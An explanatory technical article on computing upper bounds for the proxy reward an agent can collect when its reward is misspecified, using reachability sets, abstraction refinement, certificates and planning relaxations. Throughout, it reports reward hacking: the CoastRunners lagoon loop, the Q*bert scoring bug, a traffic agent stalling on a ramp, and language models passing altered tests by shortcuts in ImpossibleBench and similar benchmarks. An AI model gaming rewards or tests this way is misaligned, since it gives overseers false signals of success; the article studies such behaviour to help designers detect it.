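# Bounding the Proxy Reward an Agent Can Obtain When the Reward Is Misspecified

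## What does it mean to bound the proxy reward an agent can obtain?

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software, called the agent, acts in an environment, receives a number after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. Designers choose the rule that produces these numbers, called the reward function, but it rarely matches what they want. A clean floor or a well-run race is hard to score directly, so designers score something related that is easier to measure, such as the weight of dirt collected or the points in a game. This easier measure is the proxy reward, written R̂. The true reward, R, would express what the designers want, but usually nobody can write it down in full.

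Russell and Norvig warned in a footnote to *Artificial Intelligence* (1995) that if you measure a cleaning agent by the dirt it cleans up, a clever agent will bring in a load of dirt each morning and clean it up again. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) defines the terms now in use. A reward function is misspecified to the extent that its rewards fail to match the designer's actual preferences, and reward hacking means gaining high reward by exploiting the misspecification.

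Before training an agent, designers can ask how much proxy reward any behaviour could collect for a given environment and proxy, and how much of that reward could come from behaviour they did not intend. An upper bound on either amount is a number that is provably at least as large.

### The setting

Proving something about every possible behaviour requires a model of the environment, usually a Markov decision process (MDP). *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines an MDP as a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a distribution over starting states, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

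A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The simplest policies depend only on the current state. *A Micro-Objective Perspective of Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses a more general definition, in which a policy can choose actions at random and can depend on the whole history. A bound should cover these general policies, since the actions of a neural network with memory can depend on anything in its history.

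The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by γ to the power t. A policy π then has an expected proxy return

Ĵ(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ R̂(sₜ, aₜ) ],

where sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t. The number of steps that count is the horizon. Some tasks stop after a fixed number of steps, and there one can set γ = 1 and simply add up. Other tasks run on without limit, and a γ below 1 keeps the sum finite: if no step pays more than r, no return exceeds r/(1−γ). The quantity 1/(1−γ) is therefore an effective horizon. At γ = 0.99 an agent can collect at most 100 steps' worth of reward. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) uses a stricter cut-off, the number of steps after which everything still to come changes the return by no more than a chosen tolerance. For γ = 0.99 and a tolerance of 1% of the largest possible return, that comes to 459 steps.

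Without a step limit or a discount, the total proxy reward may have no finite bound, because any loop that gives a small positive reward on each pass and can repeat forever has an infinite return.

### Three different maxima and scores

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned a loop of this kind in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people understand the goal as finishing the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to when they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored higher than is possible by completing the course normally, and on average 20% higher than human players.

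Three quantities are easy to run together here:

- The overall maximum is the largest proxy return of any policy, that is, the highest score the game allows by any means. Formally it is the supremum of Ĵ(π) over all policies, the smallest number that none of them exceeds.
- The unintended maximum is the largest proxy return of behaviour that violates the designers' intention, such as the best score open to a player who never finishes the race.
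- The trained agent's return is what one particular agent, after one particular training run, actually gets.

OpenAI measured the trained agent's return, but a tighter circle or a better lagoon might have scored higher. Human scores are also an imperfect baseline, because people may score below the best that racing as intended allows. The natural baseline for unintended reward is the best return that intended behaviour can achieve, and hacking adds any return above that.

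Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, makes a similar distinction for a related quantity, the largest amount by which the proxy overstates true reward within a class of policies. Wahi treats this maximum as a measure of capacity, distinct from the overstatement a given optimiser encounters, which also depends on the search procedure and its budget.

### A robot with a bin

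We can work out every number exactly in a small example. A robot has 12 steps in a room with an empty bin and three pieces of rubbish on the floor. At each step it can wait, pick up one piece, drop the piece it holds into the bin, or tip everything in the bin back onto the floor. It can hold only one piece at a time, and every action is deterministic. The proxy reward is 1 for each drop into the bin. The true reward is the number of pieces in the bin at the end. The designers want the robot to bin the rubbish and leave it there, so any plan that includes tipping the bin violates their intention.

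*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes a similar robot, which is rewarded for cleaning up messes and may create work for itself to earn more reward.

The intended behaviour is to pick up and drop each of the three pieces once, which takes 6 steps and earns 3. Every drop needs its own pick-up, so k drops take at least 2k steps. More than three drops also require the robot to tip the bin, which takes another step. Five drops therefore take 11 steps (five pick-ups, five drops and one tip), which is within the robot's limit of 12. Six drops would take at least 6 + 6 + 1 = 13 steps, so the maximum is exactly 5. Random choice and memory do not raise it, because a random policy's expected return is an average over plans that each earn at most 5.

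| Plan (the robot waits out any steps left over) | Steps used | Proxy return | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bin three | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Bin two, tip, bin one | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Bin two, tip, bin three | 11 | 5 | 3 |
| Bin three, tip, bin two | 11 | 5 | 2 |
| Bin three, tip, bin two, tip | 12 | 5 | 0 |

The overall maximum and the unintended maximum are both 5, and the best intended return is 3, so the excess is 2. The trained agent's return could be anything from 0 to 5. A robot that had only learned to bin three pieces and wait would score 3 and look well behaved, even though a return of 5 was available in the same room.

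In the table, plans that earn the full 5 can end with a clean floor or with all the rubbish back on it. We can therefore infer from a high proxy return that the robot tipped the bin, but not how much harm that did.

A bound is sound if it is never below the true maximum, so any number from 5 upwards is sound here. The simplest is 12, since the robot has 12 steps and can get at most 1 per step. That bound is valid but vacuous, because it is just the largest reward conceivable. The exact maximum is easy to compute only because the problem is tiny. The rubbish has just seven possible arrangements (zero to three pieces in the bin with the gripper empty, zero to two with it full), so a computer can work backwards from the last step and find the best action in each. Realistic problems have far too many states for this. Methods that can handle them over-approximate the reachable states or relax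 the planning problem, and generally give a bound above the exact maximum.

### Why a discovered exploit is only a lower bound

An upper bound B means that Ĵ(π) ≤ B for every policy π, so one policy that exceeds B refutes it. A lower bound on the maximum needs only one policy that reaches it. Finding an exploit therefore shows that the maximum is at least the exploit's return, but not how much higher it could be. Further exploits can raise the lower bound, but they don't establish an upper bound unless the search covered every policy.

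The Atari game Q\*bert shows how large the error can be. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained agents with an evolution strategy, which makes random changes to a network's parameters and moves towards the changes that scored best. One agent finished the first level and then jumped from platform to platform, seemingly at random. For reasons the researchers could not explain, the game did not advance to the next level. Instead, the platforms blinked and the score climbed to nearly a million. The previous best score was around 24,000, according to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), so a bound set at that record would have been too low by a factor of about 40.

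The exploit was also not easy to find again. Three training runs of the same length, with the same settings, produced agents that averaged roughly 263,000, 16,700 and 5,100 points. Even the network that could trigger the bug scored low in 22 of 30 evaluation runs, which differed only in their starting conditions. A million points is also only another lower bound, because the exploit apparently could have continued indefinitely if the limit on episode length hadn't stopped it.

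Agents that fall short of the maximum are common. Skalse and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning often settles on suboptimal policies, so that better optimisation can bring abrupt changes in behaviour. Their example is Half-Cheetah, a simulated runner, where one improved method discovered a cartwheel that beat earlier performance by so much that it broke the simulator. They conclude that nobody can rule out sudden jumps in proxy reward. (They also prove that, once every randomised policy counts, nearly any imperfect proxy can rise while true reward falls.)

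Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, made an early systematic study of what happens as agents trained on misspecified rewards become more capable. They wrote nine misspecified proxies for four simulated environments: highway traffic, COVID policy, blood glucose control and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each proxy and scored them on the true reward. They mainly varied network size, by two to four orders of magnitude, but also tried longer training, finer control and better observations. More capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward. The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those five the agents' behaviour also changed sharply, which the researchers call a phase transition.

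In one traffic task, the true aim was a short average commute, and the proxy was average velocity. Small networks merged their car onto the highway and slowed the other cars a little. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. This raised the average velocity because the many cars already on the highway kept their speed, but the stopped car made no progress. A designer who had watched only the small networks would have seen a sensible policy and score. Pan and colleagues concluded that extrapolating visible trends cannot catch every case of reward hacking. So the scores of weak agents, however many there are, do not give an upper bound on the scores of strong ones.

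Later results are mixed on whether more capable models hack their rewards more. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) tested language models on programming tasks and found that more capable models generally cheated more, although the newer Claude models of the time cheated less than an older one. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) compared how often coding agents passed visible tests with how often they passed hidden tests that combined the same features. Nearly every model passed almost all the visible tests, and the gap between the two rates was smaller for stronger models but never zero. Some of that gap may be due more to weak engineering than to hacking. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

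All of these figures describe what particular agents did. The model with a 0% exploit rate and the model with a 13.9% rate faced the same tasks and graders, so the same exploits were available to both. The maximum proxy reward any agent could obtain depends on the environment, the proxy and the horizon, so it doesn't change when a better agent is used.

Wahi proves that enlarging the set of allowed policies can raise the worst-case overstatement but never lower it, because every policy in the smaller set also belongs to the larger one. The same argument applies to the highest proxy return. In Wahi's numerical example, which has five possible outputs, the best policy in a restricted family earns a proxy reward of 0.792, while a policy free to choose any output could earn 1. A bound proved for one family of networks may therefore fail for another, but a bound over all policies avoids this problem.

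### What a bound would be good for

Designers can use a bound as an alarm. If they can prove that no intended behaviour earns more than some threshold, then any score above it means that something unintended happened. The robot's threshold is 3, so a score of 4 or 5 means that a tip occurred. No policy in the model can score above 5, so a higher score would mean that the model is wrong, perhaps because the robot has found a way to trigger the counter without dropping anything. A threshold that is set too high misses some violations but raises no false alarms.

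*ImpossibleBench* applies this principle with the threshold at zero. Zhong and colleagues altered unit tests to contradict the written specification and told the models to follow the specification. A solution that follows the specification then fails, so any pass implies a shortcut. GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in one set, built from the SWE-bench benchmark by changing a single expected answer in each task. The inference holds only if the tasks are impossible, so Zhong and colleagues ran the original solution and an empty one against the altered SWE-bench tests, and discarded the 8.8% of single-answer alterations that either one passed. Wahi more cautiously treats a pass in such cases as grounds for an investigation, since an ambiguous task or an unrelated bug in the grader can also produce one.

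A silent alarm proves less than one that goes off, because a robot can exploit the reward without triggering it. A robot that bins two pieces, tips them out and bins one again scores 3, the same as the honest robot, but leaves two pieces on the floor.

A designer can also use the bound before training. If the maximum proxy reward is 5 but the intended plan earns 3, the designer knows that the reward is flawed before an agent exploits it, and can change the reward and compute the maximum again. Suppose the new proxy also subtracts 1 for every piece that a tip puts back on the floor. The running total then always equals the number of pieces in the bin, so the maximum drops to 3 and the proxy agrees with the true reward. Repairs are seldom this simple, because the better measure is often harder to obtain. Russell and Norvig observed that the cleanliness of the floor is harder to determine than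 the weight of the dirt, which is why people choose the bad measure.

A bound also limits the incentive to hack. Tipping the bin can gain the robot at most 2 over the intended plan, so reliably penalising tipping by more than 2 would make every such plan worse than the intended one. Designers can also shrink the incentive by capping the reward. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggests this as a defence against extreme strategies with very high rewards, and adds that designers may need to cap the total rather than the reward per step. For the robot, a cap of 1 per step changes nothing, because no step gives more than 1 anyway, and the maximum stays at 5. A cap of 3 on the total removes the whole gain from tipping but does not deter it. After six steps of the intended work, the robot has its 3 points and six steps left, so it loses nothing by using one of them to empty the bin onto the floor.

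## How do over-approximated reachable states give an upper bound?

In a known, deterministic environment, an agent can only earn the rewards available in states it can get to. Designers can therefore bound its return by following sets of states instead of individual policies. They start with the set S₀ of possible initial states and compute a set S₁ that contains every state the agent could be in after one action. From S₁ they compute a set S₂ for two actions, and so on up to the horizon H. In each set they find the largest reward that any available action pays, and they add up these maxima:

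B = Σ γᵗ · max R̂(s, a),

where t runs from 0 to H − 1 and the maximum covers every state s in Sₜ and every action a available there. This method is called forward reachability. The sets may include states that the agent cannot really reach, which makes them over-approximations, but they must not leave out any state that it can reach.

B is an upper bound on the return from any sequence of actions. The initial state is in S₀, and Sₜ₊₁ contains every successor of every state in Sₜ, so the state at each step t is in Sₜ. The reward at each step is therefore at most the maximum for that step, and the return is at most B. Like the robot's exact maximum, B also holds for policies that use memory or choose actions at random. Adding extra states to a set can raise its maximum but never lower it, so the bound remains valid under over-approximation, though it may be looser.

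Most research on reachability is about safety. *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis* (Althoff, Frehse and Girard, 2021) explains that if an over-approximated reachable set does not touch the unsafe states, no trajectory can enter them. The idea that the same sets can bound proxy reward is an inference from the paper, which does not include that result.

For the cleaning robot, the method barely improves on the trivial bound of 12. At the first step the robot's hand is empty, so it can't drop anything and the maximum is 0. At every later step it could be holding a piece, since it can wait any number of steps before picking one up. The maximum is therefore 1 at each of the remaining 11 steps, so B = 11.

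The bound of 11 is far above the true maximum of 5 because the sum adds maxima from different plans. It counts the reward for dropping a piece at both step 2 and step 3, but a robot that drops a piece at step 2 has an empty hand at step 3 and cannot drop another. Over-approximation plays no part in this gap, since the reachable sets in this calculation are exact. A tighter bound has to track the reward along each path, for example by recording the highest score with which the robot can arrive in each state. That takes more work per state, so it helps to have fewer states.

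### Grouping states

Abstraction reduces the number of states by putting many of them into one group. The abstract model has a transition from group A to group B if any action leads from any state in A to any state in B, and the transition pays the largest reward of the real transitions it stands for. Every real path then has an abstract counterpart that pays at least as much, so the best abstract path gives an upper bound. (Planning relaxations reach the same end by removing restrictions on the actions.)

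Suppose we track only whether the robot's hand is full, which gives a model with just two states. With an empty hand the robot can pick up a piece, and with a full hand it can drop one and earn 1. The best abstract path, found by working backwards from the last step, alternates between picking up and dropping. This gives six drops in 12 steps, so the bound falls from 11 to 6.

To find out whether 6 is attainable, we can replay this path in the actual room. The first six actions work and put all three pieces in the bin. The seventh action, a fourth pick-up, fails because the floor is empty. The path is spurious, meaning that it exists only in the abstract model. *Abstraction and Refinement in Static Model-Checking* (2009) describes this general limitation of abstraction in software, where the abstract model covers every behaviour of the program but an error path found in it may not be genuine.

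Refinement splits groups to remove the spurious path, but not every split does this. If we also track whether the floor is empty, the bound stays at 6. The group "floor not empty" contains rooms with one, two and three pieces on the floor, and a pick-up that takes the floor from three pieces to two stays within that group, so in the abstract model the floor never has to run out. If we instead track the exact number of pieces on the floor, together with the hand, there are seven combinations, and the best path through them earns 5. That path also works in the real room, so 5 is also a lower bound and therefore the exact maximum.

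In this small room, the seven combinations describe the whole state, so refinement has undone all the grouping. Grouping saves work in larger problems. In a real house, the state would also include the position of every chair, but the same seven combinations would still give a valid bound if moving chairs earned no reward and created no new rubbish.

| What the calculation tracks | Bound with tipping | Bound without tipping |
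|---|---|---|
| Only the number of steps | 12 | 12 |
| Exact reachable sets, with the maxima added up | 11 | 11 |
| Whether the hand is full | 6 | 6 |
| Floor count and hand | 5 | 3 |

The last column gives the bounds for a robot that cannot tip the bin. It can bin each piece only once, so the exact maximum drops to 3, the same as the best intended return. The hand-only bound is still 6, because tipping does not change whether the hand is full. Because this bound is loose, a designer who compared it with the intended 3 might wrongly conclude that the reward has a loophole worth 3 points. Replaying the best abstract path helps, but a failed replay rules out only that path, so the designer still has to refine the model and compute the maximum again.

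### Refining automatically

Software can run this cycle automatically. The best-known version is counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, which *Verification and Parameter Synthesis for Real-Time Programs using Refinement of Trace Abstraction* (2020) credits to Clarke and colleagues. People usually use the method to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a program can reach an error.

Cassez and González de Aledo Marugán (2015), in *Timed Automata for Modelling Caches and Pipelines*, adapted a related technique to find a maximum, the longest time that a program can take on a given processor. The time depends on the cache, a small, fast memory. If an instruction is already in the cache (a hit), the processor gets it in, say, 2 cycles, and otherwise (a miss) it may need 20. Their method works as follows:

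1. Start with a crude model in which every access can be either a hit or a miss.
2. Compute the longest running time in the current model.
3. Extract a path that takes this long.
4. Check whether a real cache could produce its sequence of hits and misses.
5. If it could, stop, because the running time is the exact maximum.
6. If it could not, remove that path from the model, along with other paths that are impossible for the same reason, and return to step 2.

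Step 6 removes a whole family of paths at once because ruling them out one at a time could take forever. UPPAAL, a model checker, computes the maximum by exploring every reachable state of a model. Cassez and González de Aledo Marugán applied this cycle to time. Reward also adds up along a path, so the cycle should work for proxy reward too, though this is again an inference.

The example program runs a loop five times, with a choice of branches inside it. With ten branches, UPPAAL explored 7,283 states using a full model of the cache and 588 using a small one, and both gave a maximum of 396 cycles. The refinement cycle was still being implemented, so this comparison shows how much a good small model can reduce the number of states explored, but not that the refinement cycle reliably finds such a model.

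Designers can also stop refining early, since every intermediate bound is valid. In a deterministic model, each refinement only removes abstract paths or lowers their rewards, so the bound never gets worse. *Transient Reward Approximation for Continuous-Time Markov Chains* (2012) proves a similar result for a class of random systems. *Incremental Data-Driven Policy Synthesis via Game Abstractions* (Sağlam, Nazeri and colleagues, 2025) shows that over-approximated reachable sets built from data only shrink as more data arrive.

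### Certificates

A bound from a complicated program is only as trustworthy as the program. Designers can avoid relying on it by asking for a certificate, a function W that assigns a number to each state and satisfies

W(s) ≥ R̂(s, a) + γW(s′)

for every transition from a state s to a state s′ by an action a. Any such function with no negative values bounds the return from every state. To see why, write rₜ for the reward at step t and apply the inequality repeatedly along a path:

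W(s₀) ≥ r₀ + γW(s₁) ≥ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²W(s₂) ≥ …

After n steps, W(s₀) is at least the discounted reward so far plus γⁿW(sₙ). Since γⁿW(sₙ) is not negative, the discounted reward so far is at most W(s₀), however long the path is.

Suppose the robot has no step limit and a discount factor of 0.99. Set W to 50.5 when its hand is empty and to 51 when it is full. With an empty hand, its best action is to pick up a piece, which gives no immediate reward, and 0.99 × 51 = 50.49 is below 50.5. With a full hand, its best action is to drop the piece for a reward of 1, and 1 + 0.99 × 50.5 = 50.995 is below 51. Waiting or tipping gives no reward and leaves the hand as it was, so those transitions satisfy the inequality too. The robot's return is therefore at most 50.5. The same two values of W would prove this bound even with a thousand pieces of rubbish in the room.

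With a step limit, W must also depend on the number of steps left. Setting W to half that number, rounded down when the hand is empty and up when it is full, satisfies the undiscounted inequality and gives the bound of 6 for 12 steps.

W can come from anywhere, even a solver with bugs or a guess, because we only have to check the inequality. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025) take this approach in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, for models with finitely many states, non-negative rewards and no discount. The models can include random transitions, in which case an average of W over the possible next states replaces W(s′). They also wrote a certificate checker and proved it correct with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL.

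Their experiments suggest that the worry about software is justified, because a standard algorithm using ordinary floating-point arithmetic often produced certificates that failed the check, probably because of rounding errors. Rounding upper bounds upwards and lower bounds downwards produced more valid certificates. Two of their methods together certified 396 of 447 test problems. Producing a certificate usually took less than a minute for models with up to 100,000 states, but it usually hit the 15-minute limit for models with more than 10 million. A certificate removes the need to trust the solver, but someone still has to find W and check every transition, unless an abstraction lets one check cover many transitions.

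### Reward loops

With no step limit and no discount, the robot's maximum return is infinite. It can bin three pieces in six steps and tip them out in a seventh, which puts the room back as it was and leaves the robot with 3 more points, and it can repeat this forever. No finite certificate exists either, because applying the inequality to each step of the loop gives W(s) ≥ 3 + W(s).

In a finite deterministic model, the maximum total reward is infinite only if the agent can reach a loop with a positive total reward. If every loop has a total reward of zero or less, removing loops from a path never lowers its reward, so some path that visits each state at most once achieves the maximum. The maximum is then at most the largest single reward times the number of states. Searching for positive loops is therefore a useful first check on a proxy reward.

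Abstraction can create loops that the real system does not have. In the hand-only model, picking up and dropping is a loop that gives a reward of 1 every two steps, so the undiscounted bound is infinite even for a robot that cannot tip the bin and can never get a total reward above 3.

With a discount, the maximum is finite again. At γ = 0.99, the trivial bound for the robot is R_max/(1−γ) = 100, where R_max is the largest single-step reward. The best hand-only bound is about 49.7, slightly below the certificate above. The robot gets the exact maximum, about 42.9, by repeating the seven-step loop. Without tipping, the maximum is only 2.9, so the loop still multiplies the obtainable proxy reward by about 15.

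### Checking the reward of a self-driving car

Reward functions for driving are easy to get wrong. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues devised eight sanity checks for reward functions, applied them to published work on autonomous driving, and found flaws in almost all of it.

Gu (2024), in *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving*, used UPPAAL to look for such flaws before training. One of Gu's examples is a car whose only route is permanently blocked. If the car loses reward for waiting and the total loss would exceed the penalty for a collision, it gets more reward by crashing into the obstacle. With a penalty of 1 per step for waiting and a one-off penalty of 50 for a crash that ends the episode, crashing gives a higher total reward when more than 50 steps remain.

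In Gu's experiment, a car had to enter an intersection, turn left and reach a goal area. The designer ranked safety first, then progress, then comfort. Gu wrote the reward as an automaton, a small state machine that runs alongside the model of the car and keeps a running total for each objective. In normal driving, all three totals rise at the same rate. If the car gets too close to an obstacle, the automaton switches to a state in which the safety total falls and the other two stop rising. Two other states lower the progress and comfort totals, respectively.

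Gu lists four queries for checking the automaton, and each one covers every reachable state of the model:

- Whenever the car is too close to an obstacle, is the automaton lowering the safety total?
- Whenever the car moves away from the goal, is it lowering the progress total?
- Whenever the car accelerates or turns too sharply, is it lowering the comfort total?
- Whenever the car is too close to an obstacle, is the weighted sum of the three totals zero or less?

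The first three queries check whether the automaton punishes the right behaviour, and the second and third apply only when no objective of higher priority is at stake. The fourth checks that the accumulated proxy reward has an upper bound of zero in every unsafe state, so that a car cannot make up for dangerous driving with progress and comfort.

These checks showed that the weights broke the intended order of priorities, because the progress reward the car accumulated was larger than the punishment for unsafe situations. Gu used the queries, which took less than 20 seconds to run, to choose better weights. The study shows that exhaustive search can find a badly balanced reward, but Gu did not compute the largest total reward the car could collect, so it doesn't bound the whole return.

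The guarantee also applies only to the model. UPPAAL cannot search exhaustively over continuous quantities such as position and speed, so Gu stored them as rounded integers and updated them by numerical approximation. A rounded model is not an over-approximation if it misses states that the real car can reach. Gu tested this by making the rounding coarser and the sensor readings less frequent. UPPAAL computed a strategy that kept the car safe in the rounded model, and Gu then ran 100 simulations with continuous motion. In two of the three settings, the car sometimes came closer to an obstacle than the safety threshold. Gu used the third setting, which had no such cases, for the remaining experiments, but 100 simulations do not prove that the car will always keep a safe distance.

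### Continuous systems

Sound methods for continuous systems enlarge the set to cover the approximation error. They need to approximate because, as Althoff and colleagues note, for many kinds of system no algorithm can decide in finite time whether a given state is reachable. They usually enclose the reachable states in simple shapes, such as boxes or zonotopes, and move the shapes forward in time. A zonotope has a centre c and a list of vectors g₁, g₂, …, and contains every point we can get by adding to c each vector multiplied by its own number between −1 and 1.

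Bjørn, Hansen and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure for linear systems in *Scalable Reachability Analysis of Linear Continuous Systems with Property-Driven Time-Step Adaptation*. In these systems, the state x changes at the rate Ax + u, where A is a fixed matrix and the input u can vary freely within a bounded set. They first enclose every state that the system can pass through during a short initial interval, adding a margin to account for the curve of the trajectories. They then use a matrix to shift this set forward, one interval at a time, and enlarge it to allow for every possible input. The system is safe if all the resulting sets lie inside the safe region. If any set extends beyond that region, the result is inconclusive, because the states outside it may not be reachable.

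We can turn this into a bound on proxy reward by letting u stand for the agent's actions, so that the sets cover every policy. If the reward rate is a weighted sum of the state variables, with weights ℓ, its maximum over a zonotope is

ℓ·c + |ℓ·g₁| + |ℓ·g₂| + …

Bjørn and colleagues already compute this quantity to test safety. Multiplying each interval's maximum by the interval's length and summing the products gives an upper bound on the total reward. This bound has the same weakness as the robot's bound of 11, because the maxima may come from different trajectories. A better method is to add the running total of reward to the state as a variable. The enlarged system is still linear, and the maximum of that variable at the end bounds the return directly.

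The error tends to grow with time because each set is the starting point for the next. Suppose every step adds a margin of 0.01 and the system multiplies distances by a factor L per step. After 100 steps, the total excess is 0.01 × (1 + L + L² + … + L⁹⁹). This is 1 if L = 1 and about 1,378 if L = 1.1. If L = 0.9, the excess never goes above 0.1, so systems in which nearby trajectories converge are much easier to bound.

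The choice of shape can add error, known as the wrapping effect, even when the system doesn't stretch the set of states. Suppose an upright square reaches 1 unit from its centre to each side and turns by 45 degrees at each step. After one step, the smallest upright box around it reaches √2 units. Turning that box and enclosing it again gives one that reaches 2 units. After eight steps, the box reaches 16 units, although the real square has made a full turn and is back where it started.

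A poorly fitting over-approximation loosens the bound more in higher dimensions. Suppose the reachable states are all those within a distance of 1 from the origin, and the reward is the sum of the n state variables. The true maximum is √n, but the smallest box around these states gives a bound of n. With 100 variables, the bound is 100 and the true maximum is 10. If the reward depends on only one variable, the box gives the exact maximum, so how loose the bound is depends on the proxy as well as the system.

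Linear systems avoid much of this trouble, because the algorithm can compute each set from the initial one instead of from the previous over-approximation. Bjørn and colleagues also save work by taking large time steps and shortening them only when a safety check fails. They verified a model with 578 variables in under 3 seconds, using 971 steps. Two older algorithms took 50,000 steps, and one needed about two minutes and the other about eleven. One of the older algorithms failed to verify a model with 270 variables, and Bjørn and colleagues point out that smaller steps would not necessarily have helped, because taking more steps also accumulates more error.

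Nonlinear systems are harder. Wetzlinger, Kulmburg and colleagues, in *Adaptive Reachability Algorithms for Nonlinear Systems Using Abstraction Error Analysis*, report that no algorithm for them avoids the wrapping effect. Designers can reduce the error by splitting the initial set into pieces and following each separately, but halving every side of an n-dimensional box produces 2ⁿ pieces, which is 1,024 for 10 variables and over a million for 20. If this takes too much computation, the sets may grow until each contains a state with the largest possible reward. From then on, every step adds R_max to the sum of maxima, as in the trivial bound.

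## How do planning relaxations bound reward in large state spaces?

Following sets of states becomes impractical when a world has many independent parts, because every combination of the parts is a separate state. Automated planning, the branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions to reach a goal, avoids listing the states. A planner describes the world by facts, each of which is true or false, and describes each action by three lists:

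- its preconditions, the facts that must be true before the agent can take the action;
- its added facts, which become true;
- its deleted facts, which become false.

Ten facts describe the cleaning robot's room. Nine are that each of the three pieces is on the floor, in the hand or in the bin, and the tenth is that the hand is empty. Picking up piece 1 requires "piece 1 is on the floor" and "the hand is empty", deletes both facts, and adds "piece 1 is in the hand". Dropping piece 1 requires "piece 1 is in the hand", deletes that fact, and adds "piece 1 is in the bin" and "the hand is empty". For every piece in the bin, tipping the bin deletes the fact that the piece is in the bin and adds the fact that it is on the floor.

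With 100 different pieces, the same description needs only 301 facts, but the room has about 6.5 × 10³¹ states. Planning can be hard even when the description is short. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that deciding whether any plan reaches a given goal is PSPACE-complete, even if no action has more than two preconditions and two effects. The problem is therefore as hard as any that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for it. Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026), in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS_1^1*, report that the exact difficulty is still unknown when every action has just one precondition and one effect. Finding the maximum reward is at least as hard as deciding whether a plan exists, because if reaching the goal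 earns a reward of 1 and nothing else is rewarded, the maximum is 1 exactly when some plan reaches the goal.

### From least cost to greatest reward

Planners usually search for the lowest-cost plan, guided by a heuristic, which is a function that estimates the remaining cost from each state. A heuristic is admissible if it never overestimates that cost. A standard way to get an admissible heuristic is to remove some of the problem's restrictions and solve the resulting relaxed problem. Every plan that solves the original problem also solves the relaxed one, so the lowest cost in the relaxed problem is no higher than the lowest cost in the original.

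The same argument gives an upper bound on reward, because the best relaxed plan earns at least as much as the best real plan. In *Max Is More than Min*, Stern, Kiesel and colleagues (2015) call a heuristic h admissible for a maximisation problem if it is never below the highest reward still obtainable. The certificate W in the previous section meets this condition.

A search can tighten the bound. For each partial plan on its waiting list, the planner adds the reward collected so far to h. Any plan it has not yet examined must continue one of these partial plans, so no plan can collect more than the larger of the highest sum and the reward of the best complete plan found. Designers can therefore stop the search at any time and still have a valid bound. Suppose h for the robot is the number of steps left. The bound is 12 before the search starts and 11 after the first step, because no first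 action gives any reward. If the search runs to the end, the bound is exactly 5.

Maximising takes more work than minimising. Extending a path never makes it shorter, so a search for the shortest plan can stop at the first goal it selects from the waiting list. But extending a path can increase its reward, so a search for the greatest reward has to continue until nothing on the list could lead to a better plan than the best one found. Stern and colleagues give the example of paths through a graph, where finding the shortest path between two points is fast but finding the longest path that visits no point twice is NP-hard. A polynomial-time method for the longest path would also solve many other problems that have no known polynomial-time method.

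Stern and colleagues also adapt a faster search that multiplies h by a number w between 0 and 1. The plan it returns has at least w times the maximum reward, so dividing that plan's reward by w gives an upper bound on the maximum. For example, if w = 0.8 and the search returns a plan with a reward of 4, no plan has a reward greater than 5.

### Ignoring deleted facts

The best-known relaxation is delete relaxation, in which actions keep their preconditions and added facts but never make anything false. Helmert (2026), in *F3. Automated Planning*, teaches delete relaxation and abstraction as two basic ideas for designing general heuristics. Hoffmann (2003), in *The Metric-FF Planning System*, proves that every plan for the original problem also works in the relaxed one. As the plan runs, every fact that is true in the original problem is also true in the relaxed one, so every action's preconditions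 still hold.

For the robot, the relaxed maximum is 11. The robot picks up piece 1 at the first step. Dropping it no longer deletes "piece 1 is in the hand", so the robot can drop it again at each of the remaining 11 steps and earn 1 every time. Adding up the maxima of the reachable sets also gave 11, because that sum doesn't account for pieces being used up either.

To find out which facts are reachable at all, a planner can build what Hoffmann calls a relaxed planning graph:

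1. Start with the facts that are true now.
2. Find every action whose preconditions are all in the set.
3. Add all the facts that these actions add.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing new appears.

Every round but the last adds at least one fact, so the number of rounds is at most one more than the number of facts, and the procedure takes polynomial time. In the robot's room, the set contains all ten facts after two rounds. Two rounds are also enough to reach all 301 facts when there are 100 pieces.

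The number of rounds is smaller than the number of steps, because the procedure takes all available actions at once. Suppose an episode lasts two steps and the robot earns 1 for each piece in the bin at the end. The robot has time to bin only one piece, so the true maximum is 1. The best relaxed plan, which takes one action at a time, also earns 1. But the quick method has all three pieces in the bin after two rounds, so it gives a bound of 3.

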